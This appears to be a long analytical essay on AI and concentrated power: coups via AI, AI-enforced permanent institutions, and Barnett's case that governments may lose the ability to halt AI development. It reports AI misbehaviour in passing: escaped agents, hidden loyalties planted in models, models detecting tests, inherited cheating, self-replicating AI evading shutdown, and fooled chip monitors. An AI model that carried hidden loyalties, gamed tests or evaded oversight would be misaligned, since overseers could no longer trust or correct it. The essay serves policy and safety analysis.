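The main disagreement is over what a government can see and do. Governments can currently stop a company more easily than they can find out that they need to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models in one evening, which supports Torges, but officials acted on a warning about a model that the public could already use. Forethought noted in 2025 that nothing required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, and the American review that began in 2026 is voluntary. Even OpenAI took about two months to understand what its escaped agents had done.

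Intervention would also become harder as the state came to depend on the company. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude, even though other suppliers had comparable models. If one company's AI were far ahead and ran the country's air defences, officials might not dare to switch it off.

A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch controlling the models' goals and releases. That would remove the threat from the company but would give a head of government more of what is needed for a coup. It also resembles the alliance that Torges ranks as one of his two largest routes.

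### Rivals, open models and electricity

Many people doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) first lists an undramatic outcome in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up, and governments adapt without much trouble. No developer has kept a long lead so far, which favours this view, and it would remain right if automated research sped up progress only modestly. But competition between companies doesn't protect people from losing their value as workers. Ten equally good AI companies could put people out of work as thoroughly as one, and their owners would still be a small group.

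Open-weight models spread AI capabilities more widely. If they stay less than a year behind the best closed models, opposition parties, newspapers and small countries will have capable AI that no leader can take away. This is a substantial protection while progress is steady, but after a sudden leap, a model from a year earlier might be far too weak to compete. Running open models at scale also takes hardware, which, as the LessWrong post points out, still comes from the same few chip and cloud companies.

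A better objection to Cotra's scenario is that a company depends on chips and territory. Its data centres are large buildings that need electricity, and the government of the country where they stand can cut the power or arrest the directors. This gives officials strong leverage over a company, as long as they act before it controls machines that could defend its sites. These measures would not restrain a head of government, who commands the police. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell a new dictator more chips, but the chips already installed would keep working.

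80,000 Hours suggests that would-be dictators may also hesitate to stage a coup with AI that could turn on them. They would also have to trust the engineers who trained it, at least until AI did that work too. Gunitsky recalls a Stanisław Lem story in which a paranoid king merges with his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but his own dreams then conspire against him. This deterrent weakens as alignment improves, so making AI less likely to turn on its users could make a coup more likely.

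Some people argue that concentrated power could be good. A single developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and a single dominant country would have no rival great power to fight. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously but replies that the struggle to become that single power could make everyone more reckless. The winner might also be a regime like the Khmer Rouge, which murdered a quarter of Cambodia's people within four years, and AI might keep such a regime in power far longer than earlier ones lasted.

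### What could prevent it

Wider access addresses the problem directly, since a plotter gains less from a powerful model if others have it too. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally. In April 2026, her rule would have made Anthropic either sell Mythos to anyone who wanted it, including criminals, or stop using it. 80,000 Hours proposes a safer version, in which developers share dangerous models only with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. A legislature with the same AI as the president could check legal arguments and military plans that its members would otherwise have to take on trust.

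Limits on government use of AI address the routes that Torges considers most likely. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy from several providers so that a hidden loyalty in one provider's AI can't affect every weapon. Designers could also require several officials to approve any major use of force. These measures need little new science, but a head of government has to accept them. Excluding a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, leaves fewer providers to spread the risk across.

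Oversight of companies can increase the risk from heads of government if it gives a president more power. On Torges's figures, a law that halved the risk from company leaders would lower the total risk by about 4 points. If the law also raised the risk from heads of government by more than about a quarter, the total would go up. Supervisors who answer to a legislature or a court, as well as to the executive, would reduce this danger.

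Audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties. Auditors would examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it, and strong security inside the company would stop even senior executives from tampering with any of these. Audits have to start early, because a loyalty planted in a model that builds other models could spread to them long before an army tests its drones. Auditors also need AI nearly as capable as the company's own, or they may miss a hidden loyalty.

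The September accord between the White House and the AI companies is poorly suited to this task. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive the reports. An auditor looking for a chief executive's secret instructions shouldn't have to report only to that executive's colleagues. Cotra wants companies to train models to put the law above the company's orders, and a third party to verify that they do.

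The most far-reaching proposal is to halt the development of superintelligence. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes delaying it until 2040. In the meantime, developers would publish all AI research, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leading developers. If the agreement to delay later broke down, no developer would have much of a head start, but dozens could break it. Someone would also need enough power to enforce the halt, which would have to cover some weaker AI too, because that may be enough to automate much of an army.

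Limits on military use and independent audits seem like the best place to start, since they would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. A determined leader could still remove many of them while seizing power. Forethought replies that some leaders might consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, and that safeguards could prevent that opportunity. It also thinks even powerful people should support such rules now, while none of them can be sure who would end up in control.

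## The argument that AI could make institutions permanent

Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. A group that used AI to take power might also lose it, so extreme power concentration requires a permanence that no past regime has achieved. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI, which they define as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make this permanence possible. They argue that an institution could use AGI to store its goals exactly and pursue them without drifting, and that if it also held most of the world's economic and military power, it could defend itself for at least millions of years.

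Lock-in goes far beyond ordinary path dependence, which people can usually escape, though with difficulty. Finnveden and his co-authors call a feature of the future locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. On this definition, a ruler who could change the rules but never will has also locked them in.

### How long constitutions last

Written constitutions are a useful comparison because their drafters usually hope they will last. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found that only half last more than nineteen years. If the risk of failure were the same every year, that median would imply a yearly risk of about 3.6%, and 16% of constitutions would reach the age of fifty. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an earlier draft by the same scholars (2007), put the share at 19%, so the constant-risk model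 fits fairly well over that period. Over longer periods, small differences in yearly risk greatly change the share that survives.

| Risk of failure each year | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 16% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | Practically zero |
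| 0.00007% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of ending about 50,000 times lower than a typical constitution's.

A constitution's actual annual risk of ending changes with its age. Elkins reported in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) that the risk peaks at about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen and falls to 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. Those rates are too low to produce a median lifespan of nineteen years, so the two estimates must rest on different calculations. Suppose the risk kept falling in inverse proportion to age, which is faster than it fell between fifteen and fifty. A fifty-year-old constitution would then have a 5% chance of reaching 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of reaching a million.

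Elkins and his colleagues blame most constitutional failures on ambitious leaders, often in a crisis. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, but in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power. A written constitution can't stop a president if the army obeys him. Finnveden and his co-authors in effect propose an AI enforcer that would have refused Vargas's order and would keep refusing it from his successors for as long as it ran.

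### Storing a goal exactly

Writing preserves only part of what its authors meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology raises. With AGI, founders could instead store a mind that had discussed many difficult cases with them, and start it up whenever a new dilemma arose. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

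A stored mind would be a computer file, and engineers already know how to protect files from errors. The simplest method is to keep three copies and trust the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and all three are wrong one time in a million. The total error rate is about 0.03%, roughly 34 times lower than for a single copy. Five copies would lower it to about 0.001%.

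The calculation no longer holds if the copies share a fault. Suppose one error in ten has a cause that affects every copy at once. Three copies then give an error rate of about 0.12%, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.1%. For stored data, the most likely shared causes are physical, such as a fire, and keeping copies on different continents protects against most of them, so the first premise looks sound.

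Copying does much less to protect an AI's judgement. If the original misunderstood its founders, every copy would misunderstand them in the same way, so a vote among a thousand copies would not catch the mistake.

### Pursuing it without drift

An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. Human values seem to be a mix of habits and intuitions that shift with experience, and an AGI's might be too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting each system to an earlier, well-tested state. Systems that need long experience for their work would have supervisors with less exposure to whatever might have changed them. Before an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original, give each the facts in a different order, and check whether they reached the same answer.

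If some argument reliably made the copies disagree, the institution could keep its systems from encountering that argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress so that no question arose that the founders had not considered. A civilisation that accepted stagnation would be easier to keep stable, but it might not develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

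Finnveden and his co-authors consider this premise less certain than the other two because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. The premise also depends on somebody solving alignment, though they argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of that problem than today's developers do. They reason that the institution would need only human-level AI, could spend years examining one system because it had no rivals, and could test how a system behaved in a simulated crisis.

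Such tests are already getting harder, since current models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that testers as capable as the system would notice any clue that gave the test away. That answer is reasonable when an AI tests a copy of itself, but weaker when the institution wants to replace its AI with a more capable one. The institution could avoid this problem by never upgrading, provided nobody else could build something better.

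### Resisting rebels and disasters

The third premise concerns an institution that is already dominant. Its AI would run the army, the power stations and the factories, so soldiers refusing orders or workers going on strike could not bring it down. It would have no foreign enemies and no richer neighbour for its people to envy. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks richer neighbours contributed to Soviet officials' loss of faith in communism.

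The institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold a decade. After twenty years at the slowest of those rates, the cost would be under $20 trillion a year, and AGI might have made the world much richer by then. The institution might also need less surveillance than this, only enough to detect weapons that could destroy it and people trying to leave Earth to found a rival.

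Natural disasters are a smaller threat. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk that one destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 a century. Over a million years, that risk alone would leave a 37% chance of survival. An institution run by machines should do better, since machines don't catch diseases. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines could keep running on nuclear power during that time.

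Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about cybersecurity, because some hacks might do worldwide damage only where power is centralised. The problem is a shared fault, as in the voting example. An institution that ran the same software everywhere would be well protected against accidents in one place, but a single undiscovered flaw could bring down all of it.

### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and his co-authors mostly argue that permanence is feasible and say little about whether anyone would choose it. For an institution to become permanent, AGI has to arrive, somebody has to align it, one institution or coalition has to dominate, and its leaders have to want permanence. If each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be about 6%. A reader can therefore accept their argument for feasibility and still think permanence is unlikely.

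They do offer one general reason to expect it eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will enter one sooner or later. At 0.1% a year, the chance of entering one within 1,000 years is 63%. This is the constitutional arithmetic in reverse. The argument holds only if some states are inescapable and the yearly chance of entering one doesn't fade.

MacAskill goes further and thinks persistent path dependence is reasonably likely this century. He means effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. He is answering the objection that the effects of present choices will "wash out" over time. He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette ball, which also keeps moving until it settles.

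He lists several other causes besides AI-enforced institutions. Rulers might stop dying of old age. Governments might design the next generation's values, so that a dictator's subjects sincerely approved of him. People might alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable. Inventions would stop upsetting the social order once there was little left to invent. If territory in space is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims it first could keep it.

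The evidence for the first of these is mixed. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Caplan's view that succession caused most ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so longer lives would matter mainly if combined with a way to prevent coups.

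MacAskill's best answer to the constitutional arithmetic is what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. A government with a 90% chance of surviving each period would have a 17% chance of surviving them all. With a 96% chance for each, its overall odds would be about even. Its yearly risk of falling would have to roughly halve each time the period doubled, though that risk need not start out tiny. Governments have often managed this for a period or two, but none has come close to seventeen.

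MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is his judgement, not the result of a model. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky, who shares MacAskill's concerns, called lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case for this century's importance and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

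### Whether AI models inherit their predecessors' behaviour

A small part of the argument can already be tested. AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI wrote its spec to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to its constitution. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour these documents describe could carry over into much more powerful models.

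Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote, and this can pass on more than they intend. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only the reasoning from attempts in which it did not cheat. They trained a second model on that reasoning, without the instruction. The second model still tended to cheat, apparently because the first model had considered cheating in that reasoning.

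Companies and customers also resist change. A new spec requires agreement from lawyers, engineers and executives, and brings unfamiliar risks, whereas the old one has been used in billions of conversations. Businesses build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o because users were attached to its manner. Public expectations can also protect good behaviour. If everyone knows that models do not favour the government of the day, a government that demanded a loyal model would visibly break a norm.

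There is some evidence against permanence. TIME (2026) reported that the details of a model's character change with each release. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, as less emotive and less positive than its other recent models. Forethought accepts that developers can probably train away a specific, easily noticed behaviour, but expects them to have more difficulty with broad attitudes and goals, which are also harder to measure. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* is sceptical of relying on a model's character for safety, but still predicts that the motivations developers reinforce in training will mostly persist as models become superintelligent.

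MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, consider the objection that competition will erase early choices about how AI behaves, because companies will build whatever customers and armies want. They reply that competition still leaves companies a lot of choice. Constitutional crises are rare, so companies face little market pressure over how a model behaves in one. Customers' wishes also depend on what they are used to. People who grow up with AI that refuses unethical requests may be horrified by AI that doesn't, while people who first use AI as a pure tool may resent any refusal.

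This makes it plausible that choices persist through several generations of models, which so far means a few years. They would matter for much longer if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Forethought imagines a model whose intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. Its supervisors might be short of time and keep the old spec as the safe default, so rules written for a chatbot would govern a far more powerful system.

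Developers can make such changes easier later by writing alternative specs now, preparing training data for them and testing them on small models. Forethought also urges special care when models gain a new ability, before customs form around it. For example, developers have not yet settled how honest an AI agent should be with people other than its user.

### Five ways it could fail

Competition between countries is a bigger obstacle to permanence than competition between companies. If several powers survive, each can overturn the others' arrangements, and a country that halted technological progress to prevent drift would fall behind. MacAskill replies that rivals could sign treaties enforced by AI, once each could verify that the other's military systems would obey the terms. Such verification could be hard to negotiate, since the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on nuclear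 inspections in 1946. He adds that competition could end without a single winner if defence became so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving.

Even members of the same ruling group may disagree about what to make permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think they could build an AI that embodied a compromise nobody could later abandon. But that would make the first negotiation more important, since a member who expects to grow stronger would do better to wait. Replacing the group with copies of one ruler might not prevent disagreement, because each copy could put its own interests first.

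Unforeseen shocks are harder to assess. Wars, coups and changes of regime have ended many constitutions, though Elkins and his colleagues found that more than half survived even major shocks. AI could help a government predict and survive familiar kinds of shock, and the argument about feasibility can show that these known causes of collapse are manageable. But a reliable estimate of the risk from unforeseen shocks would have to come from experience, and nobody has observed an AI-run institution for even a year. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 0.00007%, an observer would need more than four million years of operation without a failure, counted across all such institutions.

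Goals also become unclear as the world changes. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph, but aeroplanes had not yet been invented. A stored mind could tell later generations what the founders would have thought about aeroplanes, but it would first have to learn about them, and its answer might depend on who explained them. The institution would then have to decide whether the mind had applied its old values or acquired new ones.

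The most basic doubt is whether anyone can give an AI a precise goal. A reader of *AI character is a big deal* objected that it too readily assumes character training will have roughly the intended effect in unfamiliar situations. If that doubt is justified, founders could not reliably make their own values permanent. But an institution with the wrong goals could last just as long, and Finnveden and his co-authors expect that a world that kept building more capable AI without solving alignment would probably end up ruled by AI with goals nobody chose.

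Of the five, competition and disagreement mainly cast doubt on whether permanence is likely, while the other three also cast doubt on whether it is feasible. Together they make a million-year institution look much less certain than the first three premises suggest. They are weaker evidence against an institution that lasts for centuries, long enough to affect everyone now alive and many generations after them.

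### What to make permanent, and for how long

Some permanence might be good. People may want to protect basic rights for ever, or to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, since even one failure would be too many. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest an institution that would change only through a few processes people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. An AI enforcing a constitution on these terms would stop a president from cancelling an election but would accept amendments passed by voters.

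The history of constitutions supports designing institutions so that people can change them. In the 2007 study, a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of reaching the age of fifty, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues reason that a leader who can amend a constitution has less need to overthrow it. AI enforcement would weaken the link between being easy to amend and lasting, because a rigid constitution could survive even if almost everyone wanted to replace it. Its survival would no longer be evidence that it suited the people living under it.

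Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that the dead should not govern the living, and proposed that constitutions expire after nineteen years, a limit he worked out from actuarial tables, as Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton recount in their book's *Introduction* (2009). By coincidence, nineteen years is also the median lifespan of constitutions. Madison saw more value in longevity. A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. If they do nothing, the rules change, whereas an ordinary law stays in force and continues to favour whoever benefits from it.

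An expiry clause works only if the rules lapse. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force during the prolonged talks, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up their expiry date at the first opportunity. A government that controlled an AI-run army could ignore the date. But AI could also help to end the rules, because several countries could jointly build an enforcement system that stopped obeying the old terms on the agreed day. They would have to verify its instructions before giving it any power.

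Sunset clauses suit rules that may become outdated, such as those about particular technologies or the division of power. They suit basic rights less well, because a majority could let a minority's protections expire by failing to vote to renew them. For larger questions, such as who should own resources in space, Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time deciding what kind of future it wants. Somebody would have to keep order in the meantime and prevent any group from settling the matter early. That caretaker would be well placed to achieve MacAskill's escape velocity, by using each extension of its mandate to secure the next. In the post *Organisation-Level Lock-In Risk Interventions*, alamerton (2025) speculates that organisations could limit this kind of entrenchment by rotating both their leaders and the outside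 auditors who watch them. A caretaker government would have to include rotation in its founding terms, before its first leaders took office.

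## The argument that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI

An outcome can become permanent without an AI to enforce it if people lose the means to change it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide whether to use it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In this paper he asks only that governments keep the option of a halt open, and he lists the events that would remove it.

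### What a halt would require

The regime Barnett wants to keep possible comes from a draft treaty he co-wrote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. Owners of AI chips would have to move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, and officials would track new chips from the factory to those centres. Monitoring devices would check that nobody used the chips for a banned run, and at first inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

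States would also restrict research that weakens the compute limit, such as work on training general-purpose models with less compute. Finally, they would inspect one another, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating won't hold back for long.

People could keep using the models they already have. That would make a halt much less disruptive, since a hospital or a software company would lose only future improvements.

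Barnett's argument also matters to people who oppose a halt. A government that wanted to slow AI development, or to make developers use a particular safety technique, would still need to know who was training what. It would not need most of this monitoring if it relied on companies' own reports or on lawsuits after harm had occurred.

### Why training is easier to stop than use

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Inspectors trying to prevent training can concentrate on large sites, but to stop people from running a dangerous model, they would also have to watch small clusters and distinguish someone designing a biological weapon from someone doing ordinary biology.

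Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because the government that trained it could not prove to a rival that it had erased every copy. Developers normally hold a model's weights on many chips at once during training and save further copies as they go. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. Tamper-proof records of the training would help, but an engineer can sometimes reconstruct weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and the developer's own staff would find this easiest. An inspector who watches someone destroy a copy still can't establish that no other exists. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

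He defines "catastrophically dangerous" models broadly, to include any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help someone build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A system that only automates AI research would therefore count, even if it could not hurt anyone by itself.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen pathways, which he sorts into four groups and rates by how hard each would be to reverse.

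| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments can't find existing chips; they can't track new ones | |
| Compute limits | | Developers train across many small clusters; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; a new method needs far less compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; its weights get out; an AI spreads by itself |
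| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody deters violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

Controls on hardware are in the best condition today, because most AI computing power sits in a small number of large data centres and a few factories make nearly all the chips. But even a small share of the world's chips can be a large number. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At roughly $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would be more than 60,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model if one buyer had them all. Governments also spread chips deliberately, as the United States did in May when it cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies. States that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or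 refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

If states stopped trusting the monitoring devices, their last resort would be to cut the power and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips were off. That would verify the halt very well but also end the chips' useful work.

The compute limit could fail if developers learn to train one model across many small clusters, each legal on its own. In 2026 a group trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, using machines whose owners did not have to trust one another. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces. Responding would be harder if algorithms became much more efficient, or if a model could reach dangerous abilities by working on each problem for longer.

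Limits on research are meant to slow these developments, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries comply. Barnett discusses one of the simplest, regular interviews with researchers. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme would probably attract attention. Interviews work only as long as people, rather than AI systems, do the research.

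The third group contains the failures that the other groups are supposed to prevent. In the worst of them, a dangerous AI obtains its own computing power and copies itself to new machines faster than anyone can shut them down. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, which considered high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet. He doubts that even these would be enough, because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

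A halt could fail for political reasons even if it were still technically feasible. Businesses and armies will have more to lose from restraint as they come to rely on better AI arriving every few months, and AI companies will lobby to keep it coming. Barnett thinks a regime could be built around the United States and China, which are now holding talks on AI incidents. That would be harder if frontier development spread to more countries, and a war between the two would rule it out.

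These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and something he rates "reversible" may still take a long time to reverse. He cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons as evidence that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first of them in 1991, 45 years after they failed to agree on the Baruch plan.

### From a fooled monitor to a leaked model

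Barnett also marks which pathways can cause or worsen others. Eight of the fifteen can lead directly to the training of a dangerous model, and one of the longer routes begins with a technical trick.

Suppose that engineers in one country find a way to make a monitored chip report harmless work while it trains a banned model. When rivals hear of it, they stop trusting the readings and withdraw from mutual inspection. At this stage, better devices and patient diplomacy could still repair the damage. But without inspection, no government can show that its laboratories are obeying the limits on research, so the limits collapse and would be difficult to restore. Researchers then make training more efficient until a dangerous model needs less compute than the treaty allows, and nobody can undo those discoveries. A developer trains such a model, perhaps legally, and its weights leak. If the model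 is good at AI research, anyone with a copy can use it to improve the algorithms further, so limits on human researchers would achieve little even if governments restored them.

If each of the five steps after the trick had a 50% chance given the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. But this is only one of many routes, and most of them share the later steps. The sequence also suggests that intervention is cheapest before a leak, since a backup monitoring system that works differently from the first would cost very little compared with anything governments could do afterward.

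### How long a compute limit would last

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, 10,000 H100 chips could train it in about a month. After the requirement falls a hundredfold, 100 chips could do it in the same time, and after it falls a hundredfold again, one chip could.

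| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | 100 chips are enough after | One chip is enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20 | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

At the slowest rate, a treaty might last long enough for governments to negotiate a replacement, but at the fastest, inspectors would have to look for clusters of 100 chips barely a year after the treaty took effect. So the treaty would need a limit that officials could lower quickly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with that power, much as the European Commission can change its own threshold.

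The two ends of Barnett's range measure different things. The factor of 3 comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and counts only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The factor of 60 comes from MIRI, Barnett's own institute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the least compute used to reach each level of ability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The researcher got 60 by weighting the levels according to his own judgement, but the median was 16. He expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

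Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the figure at about 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. It warns that the evidence is poor because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. The error bars on the estimates it collects run from 1.1 to 300.

Even a reliable average might mislead, because some improvements work much better in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. If most progress is like this, someone with a small cluster gains far less from new algorithms than the averages imply. A ban on large runs would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers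 could not see which ideas work at scale.

That would greatly help Barnett's regime and weaken the fear that AI could improve itself rapidly on the chips it already has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which automated researchers invent much better algorithms but gain little from them until they have more compute for training. But the experiments behind the finding used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and applying it to frontier models requires extrapolating five orders of magnitude further.

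Another explanation for fast progress, according to Epoch AI, is that developers train on better data, including answers written by stronger models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. A limit on training compute does little to prevent such copying while the strongest existing models remain in use. Whether small clusters become dangerous may therefore depend on how much recent progress came from copying rather than scale, and nobody has yet measured this well.

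### Ten doublings in the time it takes to pass a law

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures their progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

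The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act. At the current rate, the horizon would double ten times in three years, growing 1,024-fold. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, which METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, it would double about five times and grow 35-fold. Legislators can act considerably faster. The EU amended the Act in 250 days last year and this year, during which the horizon would grow about fivefold at the current rate.

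An AI system with a thousandfold longer time horizon is not necessarily a thousand times more dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In January, METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

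The more serious objection is that tests overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. He put the extrapolated horizon for September 1, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, at 26.7 hours. OpenAI's own figure works out at twelve minutes, 133 times shorter. The gap is enormous, though some gap was to be expected because real work comes with unclear instructions and has no automatic marking.

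Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat the length of METR's tasks as a forecast of what AI will do in an office, but they are weaker evidence that governments have plenty of time. A model that fails at many messy jobs can still speed up AI research considerably, because researchers can give it the parts it does well. METR studied this effect inside Anthropic. Davidson (2026) infers from its findings, in *Updates from METR report*, that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research there, with no sign yet that a shortage of compute is holding it back. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but thinks a shortage of compute could still prevent runaway progress afterwards.

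### Acting before anyone can see the line

Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies. There is no agreed limit on how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that part of the difficulty is the lack of any measure of AI ability with equal units, like degrees Celsius for temperature. A chart may therefore show steady progress even when there has been a sudden jump in what matters.

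Barnett concludes that governments should act early. A critic can fairly reply that this argument works equally well in any year when governments can still act, including 2020 and possibly 2030. Without a measurable point after which governments can no longer restrain AI, no observation would show that the warning had been premature.

The definition of a dangerous model makes this problem worse. Barnett assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. But if a model counts as dangerous once it gives substantial help in building dangerous successors, and AI has already doubled the speed of research at a leading laboratory, some models may already qualify. Governments would then have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, and Barnett considers monitoring the running of models prohibitively hard. He needs to define "substantial" more precisely to show that governments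 still have time to restrain AI.

Some early measures can be reasonable despite uncertainty about the line, because some are much less burdensome than others. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that governments will one day want a halt, a 25% chance that waiting would leave them unable to impose one, and a 40% chance that tracking chips now would have preserved that ability. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that early tracking allows a halt that would otherwise be impossible. Tracking would then be worthwhile if the harm from losing the option were more than fifty times the burden of tracking. That is easy to believe for a register of large chip clusters. A ban on broad areas of research would be far more burdensome, so it would need much better evidence.

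Most of the measures Barnett recommends now are among the less burdensome options, and they would not stop anyone from training a model. He wants governments to find existing stocks of chips, enforce export controls against smugglers, keep chip production concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require developers to report their models' abilities, and exchange information with China.

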